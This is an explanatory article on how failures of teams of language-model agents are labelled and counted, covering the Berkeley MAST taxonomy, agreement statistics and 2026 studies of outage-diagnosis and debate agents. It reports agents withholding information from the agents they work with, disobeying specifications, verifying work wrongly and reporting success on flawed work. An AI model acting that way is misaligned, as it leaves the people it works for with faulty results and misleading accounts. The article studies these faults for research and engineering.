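# Why teams of language-model agents fail, and how much failure specifications, handoff schemas and verifiers remove

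## What counts as a failed run, and what is a share of failures?

In research on language models, an agent is a model with instructions, a running record of its work and the ability to act, for example by calling a tool that runs a command or searches a database. It can then look at the outcome and choose its next step. A multi-agent system is several agents that divide a task and exchange messages or documents to complete it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, adds the condition that the agents can affect what each other does or knows, which excludes agents that merely run side by side.

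Developers use teams of language-model agents for programming, research and office work, and many of the runs fail. To find out why, researchers read the logs, label what went wrong and count the labels. It is risky to use these counts to decide what to fix first, because "share of failures" can mean at least four different quantities, and an error that ranks high on one may rank low on another.

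### Three agents and a missing rule

Suppose a librarian wants a program that reads a file of loans and prints the fine on each overdue book. One line of the request excludes days when the library is closed. Three agents take the job. The planner, or orchestrator, splits the task, assigns the parts and collects the results. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent similarly delegates to specialised subagents. The coder writes the program. The tester is a verifier agent, which checks another agent's work before the team accepts it.

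The librarian's request is a specification, a statement of what the task requires, including its constraints and how to tell when it is done. The planner must now write one for the coder. According to Anthropic, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, a subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. The planner's note covers most of this, including the input file, the daily fine and the output layout, but it omits the closed days. The coder follows the note. The tester also works from it and writes five tests, which all pass. The planner reports success, but the librarian finds a fine for a Sunday, one of the closed days.

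The requirement disappeared at a handoff, the point where one agent's output becomes another agent's input. This handoff was free text, but it could have followed a schema, a fixed list of named fields that a program can check for presence and type. Reid and colleagues give the example of a travel-booking team in which the booking agent receives a form with no departure airport, then stops and asks instead of guessing. A schema with a field for constraints would have helped the librarian only partly, because a program can reject an empty field but can't detect that a list of four constraints should have had five.

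The trace is the full log of the run, including its messages, tool calls, results and final output. Someone who compares it with the original request could object that the planner dropped a rule, the coder never asked about closed days, and the tester checked the program against the wrong document. Each of these is a failure mode, a named pattern of faulty behaviour that an annotator marks as present or absent, so this one failed run has three labels.

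Whether the run failed is a separate question. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) counts a run as a failure when the system does not achieve the intended objectives of its task. In practice, that judgment has to come from a test suite, a comparison with a reference answer, or a person. If the librarian had tried the program only on loans due midweek, the run would have counted as a success despite the same three faults in its trace. A strict checker can make the opposite error and fail a correct answer because of its format. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores some answers twice, once by the benchmark's own rule and once by whether the right answer appears anywhere in the response.

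### How researchers make the labels

A failure taxonomy is a list of failure modes with definitions, sorted into categories. Cemri and colleagues built the best-known one, the Berkeley taxonomy, using grounded theory, a method from sociology that Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in 1967. The researcher starts without hypotheses and derives the categories from the material. In a step called open coding, readers go through traces and label each piece of faulty behaviour with a short phrase, such as "planner omits a constraint" or "tester only checks that the program starts". They compare every new phrase with the earlier ones, merge those that describe the same thing, and group the rest. They stop at saturation, when further traces yield no new kind of fault.

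The result is a draft that usually needs revision. Several annotators label the same traces independently and then compare their labels. One may have marked the missing closed-day rule as information that the planner withheld, and another as context that the planner lost, because the log lacks the same line in both cases. The annotators discuss such disagreements, then sharpen, merge, split or drop definitions, and try again on other traces until they mostly agree.

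Reading long traces takes people many hours, so a language model does most of the labelling. Researchers give it the trace, the definitions and a few human-labelled examples, and it returns the failure modes it finds. Before relying on it, they compare its labels with human labels on unseen traces. If the model labels weak testing too often, its counts of that failure mode will be too high.

Raw agreement is a poor test of such labels. Two annotators who hardly ever use a label will agree on nearly every trace, because both leave it blank. The standard correction is Cohen's kappa:

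κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of traces on which two annotators agree. Pe is the share on which they would agree if each marked traces at their own overall rate but chose them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In a hypothetical set of 50 traces, both annotators apply the label "lost requirement" to 15 traces and both omit it from 25. They disagree on the other 10, five in each direction, so raw agreement (Po) is 40/50, or 0.80. Each annotator marks 20 traces, a rate of 0.40, so by chance both would mark a trace with probability 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 and both would leave it blank with probability 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. Chance agreement (Pe) is therefore 0.52, and kappa is 0.28/0.48, about 0.58. Suppose instead that the label is rare, and both annotators mark it in one trace, omit it in 39, and again disagree on 10, five each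 way. Raw agreement is still 0.80, but Pe rises to about 0.79 and kappa falls to about 0.05.

Cohen's formula assumes that each item belongs in exactly one category, but a trace can show several failure modes at once. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) describes how researchers commonly handle this. They treat each mode as a separate yes-or-no question, then either average the kappas or average Po and Pe across the modes and put those averages into the formula. A single high kappa for a whole taxonomy can therefore hide a rare mode on which the annotators barely agree. A high kappa also doesn't show what caused the failures, because two people can agree on every trace in which the tester checked too little, even if more checking would not have saved some of those runs.

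### Four numbers for one error

Suppose the planner, coder and tester work through 100 requests like the librarian's, and 60 runs fail. Annotators read all 100 traces, mark each failure mode at most once per trace, and assign 300 labels in total. "Lost requirement" appears in 48 traces, 36 from failed runs and 12 from successful ones. In 18 of the failed runs, it is also the first error that led to the failure. The developers then fix the handoff and run the same 100 requests again, and 57 fail.

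| Measure of "lost requirement" | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Label share | 48 of 300 labels | 16% |
| Run prevalence | 48 of 100 runs | 48% |
| Share of origin faults | 18 of 60 failed runs | 30% |
| Removed share | 3 of 60 failures | 5% |

Label share is the fraction of all assigned failure labels that belong to one mode or category. It depends on how finely the taxonomy divides the other failures. For example, if researchers split "weak testing" into several modes that tend to occur together, and this adds 60 labels to the total, the share of "lost requirement" drops from 16% to about 13% even though the runs are the same.

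Run prevalence is the fraction of runs in which the mode appears at least once. It depends on which runs are counted, since the label is present in 48% of all runs but in 60% of the failed ones. Prevalences of different modes can add up to far more than 100%, because one run can carry many labels, whereas label shares always add up to 100%. Checking the sum is often the quickest way to tell which of the two a chart shows. Reid and colleagues, for example, confuse the two when they restate a label share from the Berkeley taxonomy as a proportion of the failures of multi-agent systems.

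An origin fault is the earliest error in a run whose consequences reach the final failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) formalizes a version of this idea. It calls an agent's mistake in a failed run decisive if the run would succeed once that action was replaced with a correct one, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later steps allowed to adjust. If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest counts as the cause.

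In the librarian's program, the earliest decisive error is the planner's note, even though the damage became visible only at the end. The tester's omission was arguably decisive too, since a tester with the original request could have sent the program back. Choosing the earliest error determines which agent gets the blame, but not where a repair would be easiest.

The test is also generous, because Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness", and real agents will not reliably act correctly after one step is fixed. A stricter test corrects a single step and leaves the rest of the team as fallible as before. Under that test, some failures may have no decisive step, because a run with two independent fatal errors still fails when only one is fixed. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the decisive step only for runs in which at least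 one single correction turns failure into success. A study that reports origin faults has to leave out the remaining runs or assign their origin faults by judgement.

### What a repair removes

Removed share is the fraction of the original failures that disappears after a change to the system. With F0 as the failure rate before the change and F1 as the rate after it:

removed share = (F0 − F1) / F0

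For the library team, the removed share is (0.60 − 0.57)/0.60, or 5%, and the remaining share is F1/F0, or 95%. Many papers report the gain in success rate instead, but the same gain can correspond to very different removed shares. A rise from 20% to 30% success removes one eighth of the failures, while a rise from 80% to 90% removes half. The removed share is negative if the change increases failures. It is also affected by chance, because language models' output varies from run to run. An unaltered team could easily fail 57 times on one pass and 60 on the next. The example assumes that repeated trials confirm the difference.

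The other formula measures progress towards a reference ceiling:

gap recovery = (s1 − s0) / (s* − s0)

Here s0 and s1 are the success rates before and after the change, and s* is the success rate of a better-placed system, such as a single agent that has all the information. Suppose one agent with the full request succeeds on 50 of the 100 tasks. The repair took the team from 40 successes to 43, so it recovered 3 of the 10 missing successes, or 30% of the gap. Those three runs are also 5% of the team's 60 original failures. Both figures are correct, but a paper that reports the larger one should also report s*.

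Burns and colleagues called this ratio "performance gap recovered" in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), where it measures how much of a strong model's performance comes through when it learns from a weaker model's labels. With agent teams, the ratio can exceed 1 because a team may beat the single agent that sets the ceiling. When the gap is small, slight changes in performance move the ratio a lot. The change to the system may also shift the ceiling, so *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) reports recovery against the fault-free performance of both the original pipeline and the changed one.

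### Why a common label can be a poor target

The label appeared in 48 of the invented runs, and the repair reduced failures by a net three. The repair was a new field into which the planner had to copy every constraint from the request. Of the 48 runs, 12 had succeeded anyway, because the coder guessed the missing rule or the final check didn't test it. In another 18, an earlier error had already spoiled the work. The lost requirement was the origin fault in the remaining 18, and the new field fixed seven of them. The other 11 still failed, because the coder received the rule but implemented it wrongly, or because a later mistake that had made no difference before now caused the failure. Four runs that had succeeded without the new field failed with it, because the planner copied stray remarks into the field and the coder followed them.

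A count of labels shows none of this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label from a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely occurs alongside the failure. They want researchers to freeze a run partway, change only the suspected element in the history the agent sees, and let the agent continue. Even verifying a cause does not establish how well a repair will work. According to Jin and colleagues, that depends on the failure it addresses and on how the rest of the system is configured.

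A repair may also remove more failures than its label suggests. A tester that reads the librarian's original request, for example, can catch omissions by the planner, slips by the coder and misreadings by both. It would save some runs whose origin fault lies elsewhere, including some that the new handoff field would also have saved. The shares removed in separate experiments therefore cannot simply be added. Two repairs that each remove 30% of failures may together remove 60%, or only 30% if they save the same runs.

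## What did the Berkeley study of 1,642 runs find?

Most claims about why teams of agents fail go back to one study from the University of California, Berkeley. Cemri and colleagues collected 1,642 traces from seven open-source multi-agent systems and labelled them with 14 failure modes, which they named the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST. On a narrow definition, disobeyed specifications and information lost between agents make up about 28% of the labels. People usually cite the study for a higher figure, that 79% of failures are problems of specification and coordination. That figure comes from an earlier version of the paper and counts labels instead of failures. It also includes much that few readers would call specification or coordination, such as an agent repeating a step it has already finished.

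### The seven systems

The systems organise their teams in different ways, and most of them faced different tasks.

| System | How the team works | Tasks in the study |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | Agents play the roles of a software company and go through design, coding and testing | Small programs and games from a short description |
| MetaGPT | Agents with similar roles pass standard documents along an assembly line | Small programs and games |
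| HyperAgent | A planner directs agents that search, edit and run code | Real bug reports from Python projects (SWE-Bench Lite) |
| AppWorld | A supervisor directs agents that each operate one app, such as email or music | Everyday errands across several simulated apps |
| AG2 | A toolkit for building conversations between agents | School maths (GSM), exam questions (MMLU) and competition problems (Olympiad) |
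| Magentic-One | An orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and run code | Research questions with several steps (GAIA) |
| OpenManus | General-purpose agents, modelled on the commercial product Manus | Small programs and games |

The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. We can't rank them by these failure rates, because fixing bugs in real software is harder than solving school maths problems, and the systems did not all run on the same model. The rates also don't show whether a single agent would have done better, although Cemri and colleagues began the study from the observation that teams often gain little over one agent on popular benchmarks.

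The traces are also unevenly distributed across systems. AG2 supplied roughly 600 of the 1,642, and ChatDev and MetaGPT supplied most of the rest. HyperAgent, AppWorld and OpenManus contributed only 30 each, so the way any one of them fails hardly affects the percentages for the whole dataset. Those percentages mostly describe teams that answer exam questions or write simple programs.

### From 150 traces to 14 failure modes

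MAST began with 150 traces from five of the systems, and the researchers later added Magentic-One and OpenManus. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each. Six expert annotators read them using the grounded-theory method, without a predefined list of faults.

Three annotators then tested and revised the draft in three rounds, using a few shared traces in each round. An early draft had 18 modes and the final list has 14. By the end, the annotators' agreement averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, which is very high for judgements of this kind.

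The agreement figure shows that people who had spent three rounds arguing over the definitions could apply them in the same way. It is weaker evidence that other people could, and it comes from a small sample. The released agreement data contain 19 traces, spread over several drafts of the list of failure modes, so the annotators can have tried the final version on only a few. Some of the rarer modes may not have appeared in those few traces.

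Other tests gave lower figures. When Cemri and colleagues applied MAST to systems and benchmarks they hadn't used to develop it, agreement was 0.79. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of how to debug agent teams, condensed MAST into four categories and had three people with software-engineering backgrounds label traces independently. Their agreement on the main category of each trace was 0.62, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure that handles more than two annotators. The two results aren't directly comparable, since choosing one main fault is a different task from marking every fault that applies. But they suggest that annotators agree more easily on which faults a trace contains than on which matters most.

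The labels in the full dataset come from OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from late 2024. The researchers compared its answers with human labels, both with and without labelled examples in its instructions:

| Measure | o1 without examples | o1 with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Precision | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Recall | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Precision is the share of the model's labels that the human annotators had assigned, and recall is the share of the human labels that the model found. Even with examples, about one in six of the model's labels did not match a human label, and the model missed almost a quarter of the faults that the annotators had marked. Accuracy is much higher because, like raw agreement, it also counts the many boxes that both the model and the annotators left empty.

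These errors probably fall unevenly across the modes, which could distort the shares. A repeated step is easy to see in a log, but to mark withheld information, an annotator has to notice what an agent knew and failed to mention. The published scores pool all 14 modes, so they can't show whether o1 overcounted the obvious faults and undercounted the subtle ones. This matters for handoffs because several of the modes that involve lost information are subtle.

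### The modes and their frequencies

The following table gives the 14 modes with the frequencies from the final version of the paper, published in October 2025.

| Failure mode | What the annotator marks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **System design issues** | | **44.2%** |
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | The work violates a stated requirement or constraint of the task | 11.8% |
| 1.2 Disobey role specification | An agent oversteps or neglects its assigned role | 1.5% |
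| 1.3 Step repetition | An agent needlessly repeats a step that is already complete | 15.7% |
| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | Recent context drops out, and the agent returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | The agents don't recognise when they should stop | 12.4% |
| **Inter-agent misalignment** | | **32.3%** |
| 2.1 Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without reason and loses its progress | 2.2% |
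| 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information without asking | 6.8% |
| 2.3 Task derailment | The work drifts away from the objective | 7.4% |
| 2.4 Information withholding | An agent has information that others need but doesn't share it | 0.85% |
| 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent told it | 1.9% |
| 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action doesn't match its own reasoning | 13.2% |
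| **Task verification** | | **23.5%** |
| 3.1 Premature termination | The team stops before it has reached the objective | 6.2% |
| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or the check leaves out something important | 8.2% |
| 3.3 Incorrect verification | A check takes place but reaches the wrong verdict | 9.1% |

One case from the traces is an example of a disobeyed task specification. Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a version of Wordle, a game in which the player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word that changes every day. ChatDev wrote a program with a fixed list of words. The researchers then made the request more explicit and ruled out a fixed list, but ChatDev produced one again.

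In the second case, from AppWorld, a supervisor told the phone app's agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent had read in the app's documentation that the username should be a phone number, but it used the email address without telling the supervisor, and the login failed. The example illustrates withheld information, but another annotator could reasonably add that the supervisor never asked what was wrong, or that the phone agent acted against what it had just read. This one wrong username can therefore support labels in several rows of the table.

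ChatDev also wrote a chess program that compiled but did not follow the rules of chess. The agents that reviewed it checked whether the code would run but did not test it against the rules. Annotators mark this as incomplete verification. In a failed run, this label usually appears with others, because a reviewer can only miss a mistake that another agent has made. The frequency of verification labels therefore does not measure how often weak checking was the only problem.

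### Why the percentages are not shares of runs

The 14 percentages in the table are shares of the failure labels, not of the runs, because they add up to 100, apart from rounding. Repeated steps therefore account for 15.7% of the labels, which doesn't mean that agents repeated steps in 15.7% of the runs. The totals for the three categories, 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5%, are also shares of the labels.

Another part of the paper confirms that 15.7% is not the fraction of runs with step repetition. Cemri and colleagues counted step repetition in 327 of the 400 runs with the open models Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, so it occurred in at least 327 of all 1,642 runs, or about 20%. A rate of 15.7% would mean only 258 runs.

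Multiplying a label's share of all labels by the average number of labels per run gives the share of runs with that label. A share of 15.7% would correspond to 31% of runs at two labels per run, and to 47% at three. The denominator also includes runs that succeeded, so the 44.2% for system design does not measure the fraction of failures with a design fault or the fraction that a better design would prevent.

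### Where the 79% comes from

The paper appeared in three versions during 2025, and the balance between the categories changed each time.

| Version | Systems | Specification or system design | Inter-agent misalignment | Verification | First two combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5 | 37.2% | 31.4% | 31.4% | 68.6% |
| April | 7 | 41.8% | 36.9% | 21.3% | 78.7% |
| October | 7 | 44.2% | 32.3% | 23.5% | 76.5% |

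The 79% is the sum of the first two categories in the April version, which covered a little over 200 tasks. That version's percentages for individual failure types all match whole numbers out of 601, so the 79% appears to represent about 473 of 601 labels. If each task was run once, each run received almost three labels on average. Step repetition, with 17.1% of the labels, would then have occurred in about half of the runs.

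In April, the first category was called "specification issues". The final version renamed it "system design issues", which fits its contents better, but the old name and percentage had already spread. In a blog post, *Why Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail (and How to Build Ones That Don't)*, the software engineer Tian Pan (2025) applied the old figure of 79% to the final dataset of 1,642 traces. The correct figure for that dataset is 76.5%. Shah (2025) also applied the 79% to the final dataset in *Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a guide from the software company Augment Code, and described the failures as breakdowns in production, although every trace came from a benchmark run.

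Shah also told developers that careful specification "eliminates the largest failure category". This treats a label share as a removed share.

By September 2026 the claim had become stronger still. Hayes (2026), in *79% of Multi-Agent Failures Are Specification Problems*, dropped coordination from the headline and attributed the remaining 21% to infrastructure and model problems. In the April paper, that 21% consists of verification labels. MAST has no category for infrastructure or model limits, so counting its labels can't show that such problems are rare.

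### A narrower count

Suppose one wants to know how many of the labels describe what most people mean by a specification or handoff problem. The modes can be sorted again, this time by what went wrong instead of by the paper's categories:

| Kind of fault | Modes | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| An agent disobeyed its task or role | 1.1, 1.2 | 13.3% |
| Information was lost, withheld, ignored or not asked for | 1.4, 2.1, 2.2, 2.4, 2.5 | 14.6% |
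| Repetition, failure to stop, drift, or action against one's own reasoning | 1.3, 1.5, 2.3, 2.6 | 48.7% |
| Early stopping or poor checking | 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 | 23.5% |

The first two rows add up to about 28%. In the April figures they are 11.5% and 19.1%, or about 31% in total, so the total is fairly stable even though the individual rows are not. Most of the change comes from one mode, the failure to ask for clarification, which fell from 11.65% to 6.8%.

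Nearly half of all labels are in the third row, and they account for the gap between the narrow count and the well-known one. These labels cover faults that also occur when an agent works alone, such as working out the right command but issuing a different one, or running the same search twice. MAST classes the first as misalignment between agents and the second as a system design problem, but a stricter format for messages between agents would not obviously prevent either.

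Some of these modes could reasonably go in other rows. Agents may fail to stop (mode 1.5) because nobody told them what a finished task looks like, which is a gap in the specification. Moving this mode into the first row raises the specification share to 25.7% and the combined total to about 40%. A task may also derail because a requirement got lost along the way. The narrow count is therefore best treated as a lower estimate, and 40% is a fair figure if missing stopping rules are included.

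A more awkward problem with the first row is that none of the 14 modes means that a specification was unclear or incomplete. The nearest is the failure to ask for clarification, which presupposes that something was unclear but assigns the fault to the agent that didn't ask. Mode 1.1 covers disobedience, so it requires an instruction that an agent could have followed. In the library fines case, the coder followed the planner's note exactly and violated only the librarian's original request. Marking 1.1 both there and for the Wordle program would give two different faults the same label. The library fault calls for a better note from the planner, but a better note did not help with the Wordle program.

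Cemri and colleagues nevertheless put such cases under system design. They argue that a well-organised team should catch or prevent many of its members' errors, and they cite changes to ChatDev and to MathChat, a maths team built with AG2, that raised success without a change of model. This is a reasonable position about where developers should look for a remedy, but the system-design label isn't evidence that the instructions were bad. When a model ignores a clear instruction, a developer could add a checker, repeat the instruction or switch to a model that follows instructions better, and the trace alone isn't enough to choose between them.

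### Differences between systems, benchmarks and models

The teams also differed widely in how they failed, which the pooled percentages don't show. Premature termination was common in AppWorld, perhaps because the supervisor has no fixed sequence of steps that would show when a task is complete. OpenManus and HyperAgent tended to repeat steps, and HyperAgent's checks often reached the wrong verdict. These comparisons are rough because each system has only 30 traces, but they would lead a developer to fix different things in each.

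ChatDev and MetaGPT allow a better comparison, because both wrote small programs with the same model, GPT-4o. Cemri and colleagues found 60% to 68% fewer design and inter-agent faults in MetaGPT than in ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification faults. ChatDev probably had fewer verification faults because it has explicit phases for review and testing. The standard documents that MetaGPT's agents pass along might explain its fewer design and inter-agent faults, but the two systems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the documents' effect.

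The number of inter-agent failures also varies by benchmark, though the paper seems to misreport how. Its text describes AG2 as having far fewer of these failures on GSM, the school maths problems, than on the other benchmarks. The accompanying table shows the reverse, with averages of 1.33 on GSM, 1.01 on MMLU and 1.21 on Olympiad. If the table is right, AG2's agents did not coordinate better on easier problems. However, part of the difference may come from the model, because the dataset contains AG2 runs with both Claude and GPT-4o.

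Agents repeated a step in 82% of the 400 Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama runs, compared with roughly half of the runs in the April data, which came from GPT-4-class and Claude models. The tasks and systems also differed, but a gap this large suggests that weaker models get stuck more often, and that some of the failures MAST files under system design depend on the model. The 400 runs also affect the overall share of each failure mode. One copy of the labels, Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, has 1,242 traces, exactly 400 fewer than the full dataset, and appears to omit these runs, so percentages calculated from it are likely to differ.

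These models are all old by now. CodeLlama dates from 2023, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 from 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest, from February 2025. Repeating a finished step, missing the signal to stop and acting against one's own reasoning together make up 41% of the labels. A more capable model might make these mistakes less often, even in an unchanged team. The shares of all the other modes, including those for lost information, would then rise even if no more handoffs failed.

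## Do newer models and other kinds of team fail in the same proportions?

The Berkeley percentages mostly describe models from 2024 and early 2025 as they wrote small programs or answered exam questions. Three studies from 2026 looked at agents diagnosing computer outages, debating the answer to a question, and dealing with agents that represent other parties. The mix of failures was different each time. But none of these studies gives a figure comparable to the 28% of Berkeley labels for disobeyed specifications and lost information, because the outage agent works alone, the debaters have very little to hand over, and the researchers who studied agents representing different parties mostly recorded which failures occur, not how often.

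### An agent that diagnoses outages

ITBench tests agents on IT operations. In its outage scenarios, an agent searches logs, metrics and alerts for the component at fault. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 traces of these investigations by three models. The rates of incorrect verification in the table below come from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026). They probably describe the same traces, because both papers used the same three models and the second paper ran 35 scenarios three times each.

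| | Gemini-3-Flash | Kimi-K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Mean recall (share of true causes found) | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure modes per failed trace | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Incorrect verification, failed runs | 66% | 83% | 94% |
| Incorrect verification, successful runs | 14% | 43% | 50% |
| Loss of conversation history | 0% | 7% | 24% |

Gemini, the strongest of the three models, had the fewest faults per failed run. In the experiments of Jha and colleagues, it took in about 5.4 million tokens (pieces of text) per run, compared with 230,000 for GPT-OSS, so short runs don't explain the result. The sample is small, though. If most runs found either every cause or none, Gemini failed only about 25 times. Sebin and colleagues describe GPT-OSS's failures as a cascade, in which one early slip sets off the rest, but counting the faults labelled in each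 trace doesn't show which came first.

The bigger problem for anyone interested in teams is that Jha and colleagues used a single agent. They describe it in an appendix as one model, built with OpenAI's Codex software, that could query logs and run Python.

The annotations nevertheless include labels from MAST's inter-agent category. Reasoning-action mismatch, where the agent decides on one step but takes another, appeared in 92% of Kimi's failed runs. Task derailment appeared in about a quarter of them, often because the agent started debugging its own scripts and lost track of the outage. Sebin and colleagues also mention failures to ask for clarification. These three modes account for about 85% of the inter-agent misalignment labels in the Berkeley data, although none of them requires a second agent.

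*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapts MAST to a single agent more carefully. It drops role violations and the failure modes that make sense only between agents. It redefines ignored or withheld information as a failure to carry a finding from one step to the next, and a reasoning-action mismatch as a mistake in using a tool or in locating something on the screen. Labels like these would keep readers of the ITBench traces from concluding that the agent needs a better message format.

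#### Incorrect verification as a predictor

Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure, and in the table it is much more common in failed runs for all three models. Part of that gap comes from how the label is defined. An agent that checks a wrong diagnosis and then submits it has verified incorrectly by definition. A successful run gets the label only if the agent gets a check wrong and still reaches the right answer.

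The same authors also list incorrect verification as a recoverable fault, although they earlier named it the most prominent fatal one. They call it recoverable because it also occurs in successful runs. This reasoning fits Kimi and GPT-OSS better than Gemini, since about half of Kimi's and GPT-OSS's successful runs contain the fault. But GPT-OSS succeeded so rarely that its 50% is probably based on about a dozen runs. I wouldn't treat either list as settled, particularly since the list of fatal faults also refers to Granite and Llama models, which were not among the three.

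Repeated steps were the most common single label in the Berkeley data, but in ITBench the label appeared in 71% of Gemini's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. It also appeared in more than 90% of Kimi's successful runs. The label often marks ordinary work here, because someone investigating an outage has good reason to look at the same metric twice.

MAST also has no mode for an agent looking in the wrong place, though this seems to be a large part of the problem. Jha and colleagues tracked the evidence for each true cause through the runs. Often the agent never traced the links from the symptom to the faulty component, or never fetched the data that would have exposed it. It seldom ignored evidence it had already retrieved. An annotator limited to MAST's 14 modes would have to record such a run as something else, perhaps premature termination or incorrect verification.

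One set of percentages in the same paper should be disregarded, because Jha and colleagues present the Berkeley label shares, for the three categories and all 14 modes, as prevalence rates in their own traces. The figures include 1.9% for ignoring another agent's input, which an agent working alone could hardly do. They then cite the figures to argue that a new design would eliminate over two-thirds of the observed failures. This again mistakes the share of labels for the share of failures that a change would remove, and here the labels come from other systems.

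The three models are also no longer the best available. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's version of the outage tasks with 47%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 with 46% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). These scores don't measure the recall used above, so they can't be compared directly with Gemini-3-Flash's result, but they do show that newer models still failed often.

### Debates that end with the wrong answer

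In a debate, several agents answer the same question and then try to persuade each other. For *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 debate tasks, from medical and financial questions to ethics and programming. In the usual format, the agents first answered independently. They then saw each other's answers, explanations and confidence scores and could revise their own, for up to five rounds in all. If they still disagreed, a moderator chose the answer.

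The agents ran on open models, from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to GPT-OSS-120B, so the study tests a new kind of team more than it tests new models. Of the 3,543 tasks the agents got wrong, the researchers kept the 3,211 that lasted more than one round and built a taxonomy of failures from them. A small OpenAI model did most of the labelling. The next table gives each category's run prevalence and its label share, which I calculated from the published counts.

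| Category | Typical fault | Failed debates affected | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery and correction | The group keeps a wrong idea after someone challenges it | 94.9% | 33.8% |
| Consensus and decision | The agents agree too early or keep switching answers | 83.4% | 27.5% |
| Coordination | The moderator or the division of roles makes things worse | 53.0% | 12.3% |
| Tools and evidence | The agents miss, misread or invent evidence | 44.5% | 11.3% |
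| Reasoning and task understanding | An agent guesses or misreads the question | 43.3% | 11.9% |
| Communication | The agents talk past each other or contribute little | 14.2% | 3.2% |

Recovery failures appeared in almost every failed debate but make up only about a third of the labels.

The 94.9% is less informative than it looks. In the usual format, a debate continues past the first round only if the agents disagree. Pitre and colleagues selected longer debates that ended with a wrong answer, so the agents had disagreed and failed to resolve it correctly, which is very nearly the paper's definition of a recovery failure. The labelling instructions also favour a high figure, because in them the researchers asked the model to explain why the debate failed and gave "failed recovery" and "premature consensus" as examples of suitable tags.

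Human annotators checked the labels on 200 failed debates. The model's categories matched the agreed human labels well, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.91. The annotators agreed with each other at 0.82 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels two people share divided by the number that either used. Neither measure corrects for chance agreement, which is high for a label that fits almost every failed debate.

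#### The comparison with successful debates

Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 successful debates for comparison, which the Berkeley study did not do. At least one error appeared in 91.2% of them, with an average of 2.4. Faulty reasoning appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates, and problems with tools or evidence appeared in 39% of successes and 38% of failures. Premature consensus was much more common in failed debates (71%, against 20% of successes), as was persistent wrong framing, where the group sticks to a mistaken reading of the problem (60% against 8%).

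These labels don't establish that premature consensus ruins debates, because the labeller received different instructions for failed and successful ones. It knew that the failed debates had failed, but for the successful ones it saw no outcome and had to quote evidence for each error. The researchers say they interpret only large gaps between the two groups for this reason.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that even a large gap between correct and incorrect debates may not be reliable. To train an early-warning system, the researchers assembled 304 debates in pairs, one correct and one incorrect on the same question, and had a model label them all without access to the outcomes. The model found premature consensus in 134 debates and failed recovery after disagreement in 136. Each group was split almost evenly between correct and incorrect debates, so the gap nearly disappeared. This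 isn't an exact repeat, because the definitions were somewhat stricter and the debates tended to be longer, but it is the fairer comparison.

Some of the paper's most useful numbers don't depend on a labeller. In six of the datasets, the researchers compared the majority answer in the first round with the final answer. Groups whose first majority was wrong recovered about a third of the time, while groups that began with a correct majority lost it about 9% of the time. About 92% of the debates that ended with a wrong answer had started with a wrong majority. Pitre and colleagues emphasise the failure to correct mistakes over the mistakes themselves, but one could equally say that most failed groups began with too few members who knew the answer.

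#### Evidence and roles

That second reading fits the paper's experiments on team design, which compared setups that differed in one respect on the same questions. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, question sets that require facts from several documents, access to retrieved evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, a relative reduction of 51% (confidence interval about 44% to 59%). Without retrieval, the agents had to answer from memory, so the change supplied missing facts without necessarily changing how the agents talked to each other.

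Explicit roles, such as sceptic or verifier, had no detectable effect. One team's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39% to 71% when it had roles, but those roles included a reader with access to the supporting documents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of roles. On financial questions, where the teams had tools with or without roles, adding roles changed accuracy from 47% to 49%, 51% to 47% and 48% to 44% in three different teams. Going from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures either, but it increased the share of debates in which the group overrode a correct minority from 11% to 18%.

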